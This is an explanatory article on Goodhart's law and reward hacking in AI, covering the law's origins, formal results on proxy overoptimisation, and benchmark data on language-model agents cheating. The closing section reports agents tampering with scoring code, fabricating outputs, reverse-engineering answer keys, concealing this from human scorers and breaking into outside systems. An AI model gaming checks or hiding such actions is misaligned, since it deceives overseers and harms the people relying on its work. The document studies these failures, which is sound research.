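# Goodhart's law and learned intermediate objectives: when a valid proxy makes a system worse at its task

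## True goals, proxies and learned intermediate objectives

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with a goal once somebody starts optimising the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy, and people now apply it to schools, hospitals, companies and artificial intelligence. It matters in AI because designers can seldom train a system directly on the true goal, which is success on the underlying task. Instead, they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The proxy is often itself a product of machine learning, such as a network that predicts what people will approve of, or a program's own estimate of how far it is from completing its task.

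When a proxy fails, engineers try to improve it by making it more accurate, restricting it to realistic targets, or closing its loopholes. In some experiments this worked as intended, but in others the improved proxy left the system worse at its task.

### Where the law comes from

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. His 1970 estimates suggested that the quantity of money moved in a fairly stable way with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because a stable relationship would let it steer by interest rates alone. After the Bank lifted the controls in 1971, banks began to compete hard for deposits, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, while Goodhart attributes much of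 the breakdown to the change of regime. In his memoir, *Whither Now?*, he writes that similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He did not mean it as a theory, and in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a throwaway line based on some limited observation. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, reworded it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), gave the version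 that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart’s Law?*, has a homely illustration. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. A government that rationed rings in order to slow population growth would find that people marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but births never depended on the rings. (Later theorists count four different ways in which such a link can break.)

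Both wordings describe a measure that stops being informative. Neither is a claim that the outcome gets worse, and neither implies that a better measure would improve it.

### A robot with a parcel

For example, a delivery robot might have to carry a parcel from the entrance of an office building to a desk on the far side. A wall with one door runs down the middle of the building. The true goal is for the parcel to reach the right desk intact and within a reasonable time.

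The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns camera images into movements. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. The robot makes a trip, a program assigns numerical rewards, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training maximises the total reward over a trip, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

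The reward that matches the goal exactly would be one point for a delivered parcel and zero for anything else. But an untrained robot moves mostly at random and almost never finds the desk, so nearly every trip scores zero and the robot has too little to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in NetHack, a game won by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that a reward for winning alone gives no usable signal. Researchers commonly train on the game's score instead, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

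Other goals come up often enough but are hard to write down. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, where someone has to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort and traffic law against one another.

So the robot's designers need stand-ins. One option is a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's preferences. Staff watch pairs of video clips of the robot's trips and pick the better trip in each pair, and the network learns to give each trip a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that people prefer trip A to trip B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The robot is then trained with r as its reward.

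The designers can also divide the journey into stages. One part of the system sets a subgoal, such as the doorway, and another part learns to reach it.

Or the robot can plan. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action: given the present camera image and "forward two metres", it predicts what the robot would face next. A planner uses it to try out many sequences of actions without moving a wheel. To choose among the imagined futures it needs a number for each, the planning cost, and it picks the sequence with the lowest. Many world models work on compressed descriptions of images, lists of numbers called latents, and as *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) explains, the typical cost is just the distance between the latent of the imagined end state and the latent of the goal. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the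 Bottleneck*, studied a common version of this in a simulated world with two rooms, a dividing wall and a door, much like the robot's building. The cost there is

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖²

where ẑ_T is the latent that the world model predicts for the last imagined step and z_goal is the latent of a picture of the goal. The formula presumes that a small distance between latents means a short way to go in the building. A spot just behind the wall from the desk shows what could go wrong, since it may be half a metre away from the desk and a long drive from it.

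### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score in a way that does not serve the true goal. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 NetHack competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, making no progress towards the amulet. A current example is language-model agents tampering with the tests they are supposed to pass.

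Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the true goal, optimisation would do damage, but nobody would call that hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. They therefore require that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some ordinary "base" policy, and they count a case as hacking only if optimisation pushes the true reward below what the base policy achieved. Metres driven per minute might qualify as a proxy for the robot under that definition, because the faster ordinary trips are mostly the good ones, but a robot optimised for it would drive laps of the lobby.

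### Written proxies and learned ones

Ten points for each checkpoint along the corridor is a hand-written proxy. The rule stays the same throughout training, and an engineer can read all of it. But the rule alone may not reveal how an agent could exploit it, because that also depends on the environment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, which awards points for hitting targets laid out along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

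A learned intermediate objective is a proxy that a network learns from data and that sits between the true goal and the system's actions. Examples include reward models, learned subgoals and learned planning costs. Such a proxy depends on its training data, so a reward model trained on a different set of clips gives the same behavior a different score. People also can't find loopholes in the proxy by reading it through.

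The reward model also has to score inputs that the optimiser selects. The designers check the model on trips much like the ones it learned from. Training then searches for the trips with the highest scores, and a trip can score high because it is good or because the model overrates it. A harder search, usually called more optimisation pressure, finds more overrated trips. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model's data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true performance falls.

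A planner can have a similar problem without any further training. Singh fitted a planning cost to real camera frames, but a planner applies its cost to imagined ones. With one of the world models he tried, the imagined frames had drifted far enough from real ones to make the cost unreliable. The average error on a held-out test set is therefore a weak guide to the error on the inputs that determine what the robot does.

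### Four senses of "valid"

Researchers value proxies for quite different reasons. Here, a proxy is valid if it passes the stated test of quality, which is one of four. Enforcing validity means adding a penalty, constraint, filter or selection rule that makes the proxy pass.

| Sense | Test | On the robot | Ways to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The proxy's number matches the true value where somebody has measured both | The predicted time to the desk agrees with the stopwatch | Retrain until the error is below a limit, or keep the model with the lowest error |
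| Feasibility | The system can actually reach the target | The subgoal is a spot on the corridor floor, not a spot inside the wall | Discard or penalise subgoals that are out of reach |
| Faithful meaning | A quantity with a human name carries that information and no other | The "door open" signal depends on the door and not on the time of day | Train the signal on human labels and penalise whatever else leaks into it |
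| Resistance to exploitation | No route to a high score bypasses the task | Circling past one checkpoint earns nothing extra | Pay for each checkpoint once, or penalise known tricks |

A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, researchers trained an image-translation system called CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the maps back into photographs, with the requirement that the final photograph match the original. A street map has no room for all the detail in a photograph, so the network learned to hide that detail in the map as a faint pattern that people cannot see. It accurately reproduced black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. The map looked convincing and the reconstruction was accurate, but parts of the map encoded details of the photograph instead of representing what they appeared to show.

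Skalse and colleagues define a strict form of resistance to exploitation. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This is a far stronger requirement than rewarding each checkpoint only once.

### Whether the remedy can hurt

Wang and colleagues sort the remedies for reward hacking into three families: making the reward signal richer and more faithful to the goal, limiting how far the policy is optimised, and updating the evaluator as the policy changes. The first makes the proxy more valid, and sometimes that is enough. When OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of video clips, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

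This may not always go so smoothly, because a proxy also has to get a half-trained system moving towards the goal, and the four tests check only whether the proxy is right about the goal. Suppose the robot's designers remove every bonus that a policy could exploit. The only reward left is one point for a delivered parcel, which no trick can inflate, but the robot is back to scoring zero on nearly every trip. Or suppose they accept only subgoals that the robot can already reach almost every time. Early in training, those are spots a step or two away, so the doorway is excluded. These examples show that a stricter test can remove something the learner was using. They don't show that validity itself does harm, and a sensible engineer would stop well short of both extremes.

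"Worse" can also mean different things. If the designers tighten the robot's proxy, they can compare the tight version with the loose one. If both end up delivering 95 parcels in 100, but the tight version needs 50,000 practice trips and the loose one needs 10,000, then tightening has only slowed learning. If the tight version levels off at 80 however long it trains, the final result is worse. The tight version might also be able to reach 98 eventually, against 95 for the loose one, but still be at 60 when the money runs out after 20,000 trips. In that case, its result is worse only because the budget is limited.

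Reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards for progress, shows that speed and final result really can come apart. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recalls a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Let φ be any score for places in the building, for instance nearness to the desk, and for each move from a place s to a place s′ pay the robot an extra

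F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. These payments leave the best policy exactly as it was. The reason is easiest to see with γ equal to 1: along any route the intermediate terms cancel, the total depends only on where the robot starts and where it stops, and driving in circles earns nothing. So two rewards can share the same best policy and still differ greatly in how long a robot takes to find it. A plain checkpoint bonus that pays out again on every lap has no such guarantee. It may speed up the early trips and still change which policy is best.

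Distinguishing a slow start from a permanent loss requires the whole learning curve, not just a single success rate after a fixed number of trips. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also advises logging real task metrics, such as the number of parcels delivered, separately from the training reward. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a repair to the proxy had helped or hurt. Planners are also limited in how many futures they can simulate before acting and how many steps they can take before the trial ends, so a planning objective that looks poor after 50 steps may look fine after 150.

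## The four forms of Goodhart's law and what has been proved about them

Rationing wedding rings would not lower the birth rate, because rings do not cause births. Other proxies fail for other reasons, and a fix for one kind of failure may not help with another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their simplest model, someone wants a high value of a goal G but can observe only a measure M, so they keep the options whose M is above some threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure.

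### The four forms

The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and each score equals the answer's real quality plus a random error. The top-scoring answer is probably good, but its error is probably also positive, so on average its quality is lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid this, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

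In the extremal form, optimisation can push a system into a range where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model that learns to favour length because its training data contains only cases where the longer answer is better. A policy trained against it then writes answers much longer than any in the data, and at that length the extra words no longer help. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The learned relationship may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change in behaviour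 is sharp and comes only as the system scales up.

In the causal form, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model that uses length as a sign of quality will be right about most ordinary answers. But a policy that pads its answers raises the score without improving their quality. This can happen without pushing the measure to an extreme, since one padded sentence is enough. It can also happen when the designer has the facts right. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses good wind data to pick a site and then builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

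The adversarial form requires a second agent with goals of its own. The usual example is colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. With a learned proxy, the second agent could be the policy itself, if it chose its outputs to manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for this, and warned that their measurements might not hold for stronger ones.

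Several forms can occur at once. A reward model whose scores depend on length might be noisy, wrong about very long answers and easy to exploit by padding. More training data of the same kind would reduce the noise but might do little to prevent the padding.

### Noise alone only disappoints

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Let M = G + noise, where the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Then

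E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

The left side is the average goal value among options that score m. If the goal and the noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and options that score 4 have an average goal value of 2. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction is 4/5 and the average is 3.2.

So the score overstates an option's value, but an option with a higher score is still better on average. Someone who knows the two variances can correct the overstatement with Bayes' rule, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form to beat. The correction wouldn't change which option to pick.

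More accuracy always helps in this model. Suppose the goal has variance 1 and somebody picks the highest-scoring of 100 options. If the noise variance is also 1, the pick has an average goal value of about 1.8. This rises to about 2.2 if the noise variance is 0.25, and to about 2.5 with a perfect measure. If Goodhart's law involved only this kind of noise, more optimisation would never do harm, and the more accurate of two proxies would always select better. Gao and colleagues use the same formula to argue that something else must have affected their experiments, where true performance first rose and then fell.

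### Errors with heavy tails

The formula depends on the errors being normally distributed. Normal distributions have thin tails, so very large errors are rare enough to ignore. Under a power law, where the frequency of errors of size x falls off like 1 over some power of x, very large errors are uncommon but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this difference can decide whether optimisation does harm. They kept the equation M = G + error, with the error independent of the goal, and studied the effect of selecting a smaller and smaller top fraction of the options. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful.

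| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though the correlation between M and G among the kept options slowly falls towards zero |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of an unselected option |
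| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | M remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation between M and G among the kept options turns negative |

The third row has an intuitive explanation. The goal never exceeds 1, so a score of 50 must be almost entirely error. When selection is that strict, an option's quality has almost no effect on whether it passes, so the options that pass are only as good as a random draw.

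El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller top fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the measure stays useful until selection narrows to about half of all options. With 0.99, the limit is 14%, and keeping only the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Yet most people would be very happy with a reward model that correlated with the truth at 0.99. If the errors were normally distributed, the corresponding rule would let a measure with that correlation stay useful until selection reached roughly one option in 50 billion.

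El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of a recommendation system. A simulated user's tastes drifted towards whatever the system had already shown, and the measure underestimated the strength of this drift. The measure and the true goal were otherwise identical, and their scores correlated at 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. Out of 100,000 candidates, the best one scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the one that the measure ranked first scored 986. They don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a single wrong number in a measure can be enough to make its top-ranked candidate perform badly on the true goal.

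### When the error depends on the goal

The independence assumption seems implausible for a learned proxy, because a reward model may well make its largest mistakes on bad answers of a kind it has never seen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore also built a worst case in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they dominate the very top of the ranking. A designer who checked the average and variance of the errors, even separately for good and bad options, would find nothing wrong with this proxy.

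In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze two cases in which the goal and the error are dependent. In the first, the goal and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes little. The goal still rises without limit, while its correlation with the measure among the kept options goes to zero. They call this outcome benign.

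Their second case has a thin-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, arranged so that large errors tend to go with low goal values. Here, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. At a threshold m, the average goal among the kept options shrinks roughly like

(η/m)^(b−1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. At a threshold of 10η, the average is about 1/100 if b is 3 and 1/1000 if b is 4. So the goal collapses faster when the error has a thinner tail, which is the reverse of what happens under independence.

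The same expression also gives the approximate fraction of options that clear the threshold. The version with the thinner tail has a lower average at 10η because fewer options clear that threshold, which makes the selection stricter. Selecting the same small fraction of options in both versions gives about equally bad results. The result is therefore a good reason to worry about how errors and goals are related, but it doesn't show that better-behaved errors do more damage or give much reason to prefer heavy tails.

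### Overoptimisation curves from 2022

To measure overoptimisation in language models without collecting a very large number of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

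They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original one with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, this is just log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

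best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α measures how much initial optimisation helps, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and the gain there is 1. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. If a better reward model halves β, the peak is twice as high and comes at twice the distance.

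In the experiments, larger reward models did have a lower β. More data also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Some weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, whether their accuracy came from size or from data. If this holds up, accuracy on such comparisons is a decent guide to how hard one can optimise against a reward model, at least among models built in the same way.

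A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, presumably because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping earlier and didn't improve the trade-off between distance and gold score, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during optimisation should add βd·log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. They associate α with regressional losses, which retraining would not reduce, and think that β mostly reflects the extremal form.

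These models are several generations old, so the fitted numbers are mainly of historical interest. The gold model was also an unusually convenient standard, because it was closely related to the proxies and its scores were perfectly consistent. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people actually want.

### Why almost no proxy is unhackable

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can safely optimize a particular kind of proxy. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe no matter how hard, or by what method, it is optimized. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it may rank the two as equal.

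Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. A small change in the true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

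Even the safe proxies in this example become hackable if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy that ignores the kitchen scores the first robot higher, 1 to 0.9, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1.9 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. If the robot may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is short if the robot can pick a policy by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then stick with it. Suppose both rewards vary between policies but never rank a pair in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Tossing the coin between these two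 gives a scale of mixtures, from a 0% to a 100% chance of picking the best policy. Under each reward, every policy is worth the same as one of these mixtures. If a policy matched the 60% mixture under the proxy and the 40% mixture under the true reward, the 50% mixture would be worse than that policy under the proxy and better under the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must have the same place on the scale under both rewards, and the two rankings are identical. The result also covers policies that choose randomly at each step, but the proof is harder.

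If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. Ignoring the policies that score badly on the proxy doesn't guarantee this, and neither does limiting the robot to almost deterministic behaviour.

Engineers therefore can't achieve this kind of resistance to exploitation by closing one loophole at a time, because some pair of policies stays in the wrong order until the ranking is exactly right. But as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, this standard is very strict, arguably too strict. It treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster, and the misordered pair may consist of policies that no training run would ever find, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

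### Where the true reward turns down, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy does harm. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and paired true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. In the rest, there was no such drop, even though the proxies were imperfect.

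Their explanation is geometric. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in that space, and policies further along in that direction earn more. The angle between the directions of two rewards measures how different the rewards are. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

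Training starts somewhere inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this raises the true reward too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and follows it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose the angle is 60°. On the first leg, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. Then the path hits a face and turns another 60° away from the true reward. Each unit now adds only 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward.

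This slowdown is the basis of their stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the true reward can only fall if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ. And cos φ is just the proxy's gain per unit of distance (for a proxy vector of length 1). So training should stop when

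proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ

In the example, sin 60° is about 0.87. The first leg gains 1 per unit, so training may continue along it. The second leg gains only 0.5, so training stops at the face, before the true reward has fallen.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It gave up this much because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall, when most of the others would still be rising. Many of the experiments had no drop even without the rule, so plain optimisation would often have been the better choice. The rule makes most sense where a fall in the true reward would do serious harm.

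A more accurate proxy helps here as well, because a smaller θ allows training to run longer and less reward is lost. But the designer has to know θ or an upper bound on it. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer believes, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Limited information and limited capability

Early stopping is one way of holding back an optimiser. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable agent, holding back is unavoidable. They consider objectives that score outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. The designer's real preferences are too complicated to write down, so the proxy contains only a certain number of bits of information about them. Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits for a proxy to be safe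 in the hands of an agent that knows its environment and optimises fully:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V₀)

V† is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. V₀ is roughly the value that results when a capable agent optimises an arbitrary reward unrelated to human preferences, plus a margin for variability in that value. D is again the KL divergence, here between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V₀. p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

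If the acceptable value is 0.5 and V₀ is 0.01, D is only about 2.3 bits, but the factor 1/p can make the minimum much larger. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives rather than one good outcome. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might include millions or billions of outcomes.

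The weakest point of the argument is probably the theorem's assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People train reward models precisely because judgements about some cases carry over to others. A second theorem allows for known groups of outcomes, with all outcomes within each group having the same value. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the probability of reaching a group. If the groups are broad and easy to reach, the minimum could be quite small. Marklund and colleagues expect it to stay enormous in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be out of reach together. That may be right, but it is an empirical judgement that the proof doesn't establish.

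Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some low level of pressure, lets the agent do better than any policy chosen without information, provided the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in reality. So under their assumptions, a proxy with limited information can be both safe and useful, but only for an agent of limited capability. The theorem doesn't show how large the benefit is or how to find the right level of pressure. It also doesn't cover a designer who keeps correcting the proxy while the agent is at work, an approach they consider promising.

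An agent can fall short of the best possible result without causing a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose measuring the damage against two reference points: the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the first. Performance is catastrophic when it falls a substantial part of the way from the first to the second, which would mean that the agent had undone much of what people had built.

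### What greater accuracy guarantees

These results generally support the usual remedy of using a more accurate proxy. This tends to postpone the point at which optimisation becomes harmful and often leads to a better result before that point, but the benefit depends on what kind of accuracy has improved.

Suppose a goal's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are two measures of it. The first has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and heavy-tailed errors, and the second has a correlation of 0.9 and normal errors. The first works better for selecting the top-scoring half of the options. As selection gets stricter, however, the average goal value of the options selected with the first measure eventually falls back towards 0.5, while with the second it climbs towards 1. A designer who chose the measure with the higher correlation would therefore choose the worse one for a powerful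 optimiser.

Most of the theorems also leave out learning. They describe which options a given amount of selection would pick, or where a path of steepest improvement would lead, rather than how fast a real system learns from its scores. A reward model can rank answers correctly and still train the policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy currently produces (low reward variance). A limited agent may even do better with a reward that differs from the true goal. None of these results shows that the more valid of two proxies always trains the better system.

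## Language-model agents that exploit their tests, and what stricter tests cost

The theorems describe idealised optimisers, so they can't show how often real systems exploit their proxies. There is now a fair amount of data on this for language-model agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to do a task, running commands on a computer and reading the output until it submits a result. Developers train and test agents on tasks that a program can check, such as repairing software until its tests pass. Some agents pass these checks without doing the task, which is the main practical reason to make proxies hard to exploit.

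### What an automatic checker rewards

An explainer in the Hindustan Times, *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task hundreds of times, and training reinforces every step of each attempt that ends in a pass. The checker examines only the end result, so an attempt that cheated gets as much reinforcement as one that did the work. (Developers can check the intermediate steps too, though that has problems of its own.)

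Cheating is possible because a checker tests for only a few signs of a finished job, and an agent may be able to produce those signs without doing the job. For example, a program that checks that a report contains three plausible numbers can't detect whether the agent calculated them.

The problem gets worse as tasks get harder, because cheats make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts. If an agent makes 100 attempts at an easy task, solves it honestly in 60 and cheats successfully in 2, about 3% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it makes 100 attempts at a hard task, it might solve it honestly in only 2 and cheat successfully in 2, so half of the rewarded attempts would be cheats.

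The same weakness affects tests of finished models. In June 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations worked together to reverse-engineer the system that generated the answer keys to their tasks. They then spent days working on a way to hide this, because a human scorer might have disqualified them. In July, agents from these evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

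### How often agents cheat

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through log files or speeding up a program. The agents' instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader that the agents couldn't access recomputed the right answers, partly on hidden data. Thaman separately used fixed rules to search each run's log for six kinds of exploit, such as altering the scoring code or inventing the output of a skipped step. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

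Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12 but the available exploits were the same. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be chance for any single model. When models showed their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

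These models are now old. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers current models, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

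| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rate of cheating varies widely, even among Google's models, so current agents don't inevitably cheat often. But a low rate may still be unsafe. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 20 independent opportunities a day, it would have a 15% chance of cheating at least once that day at a rate of 0.8%, and a 57% chance at a rate of 4.1%.

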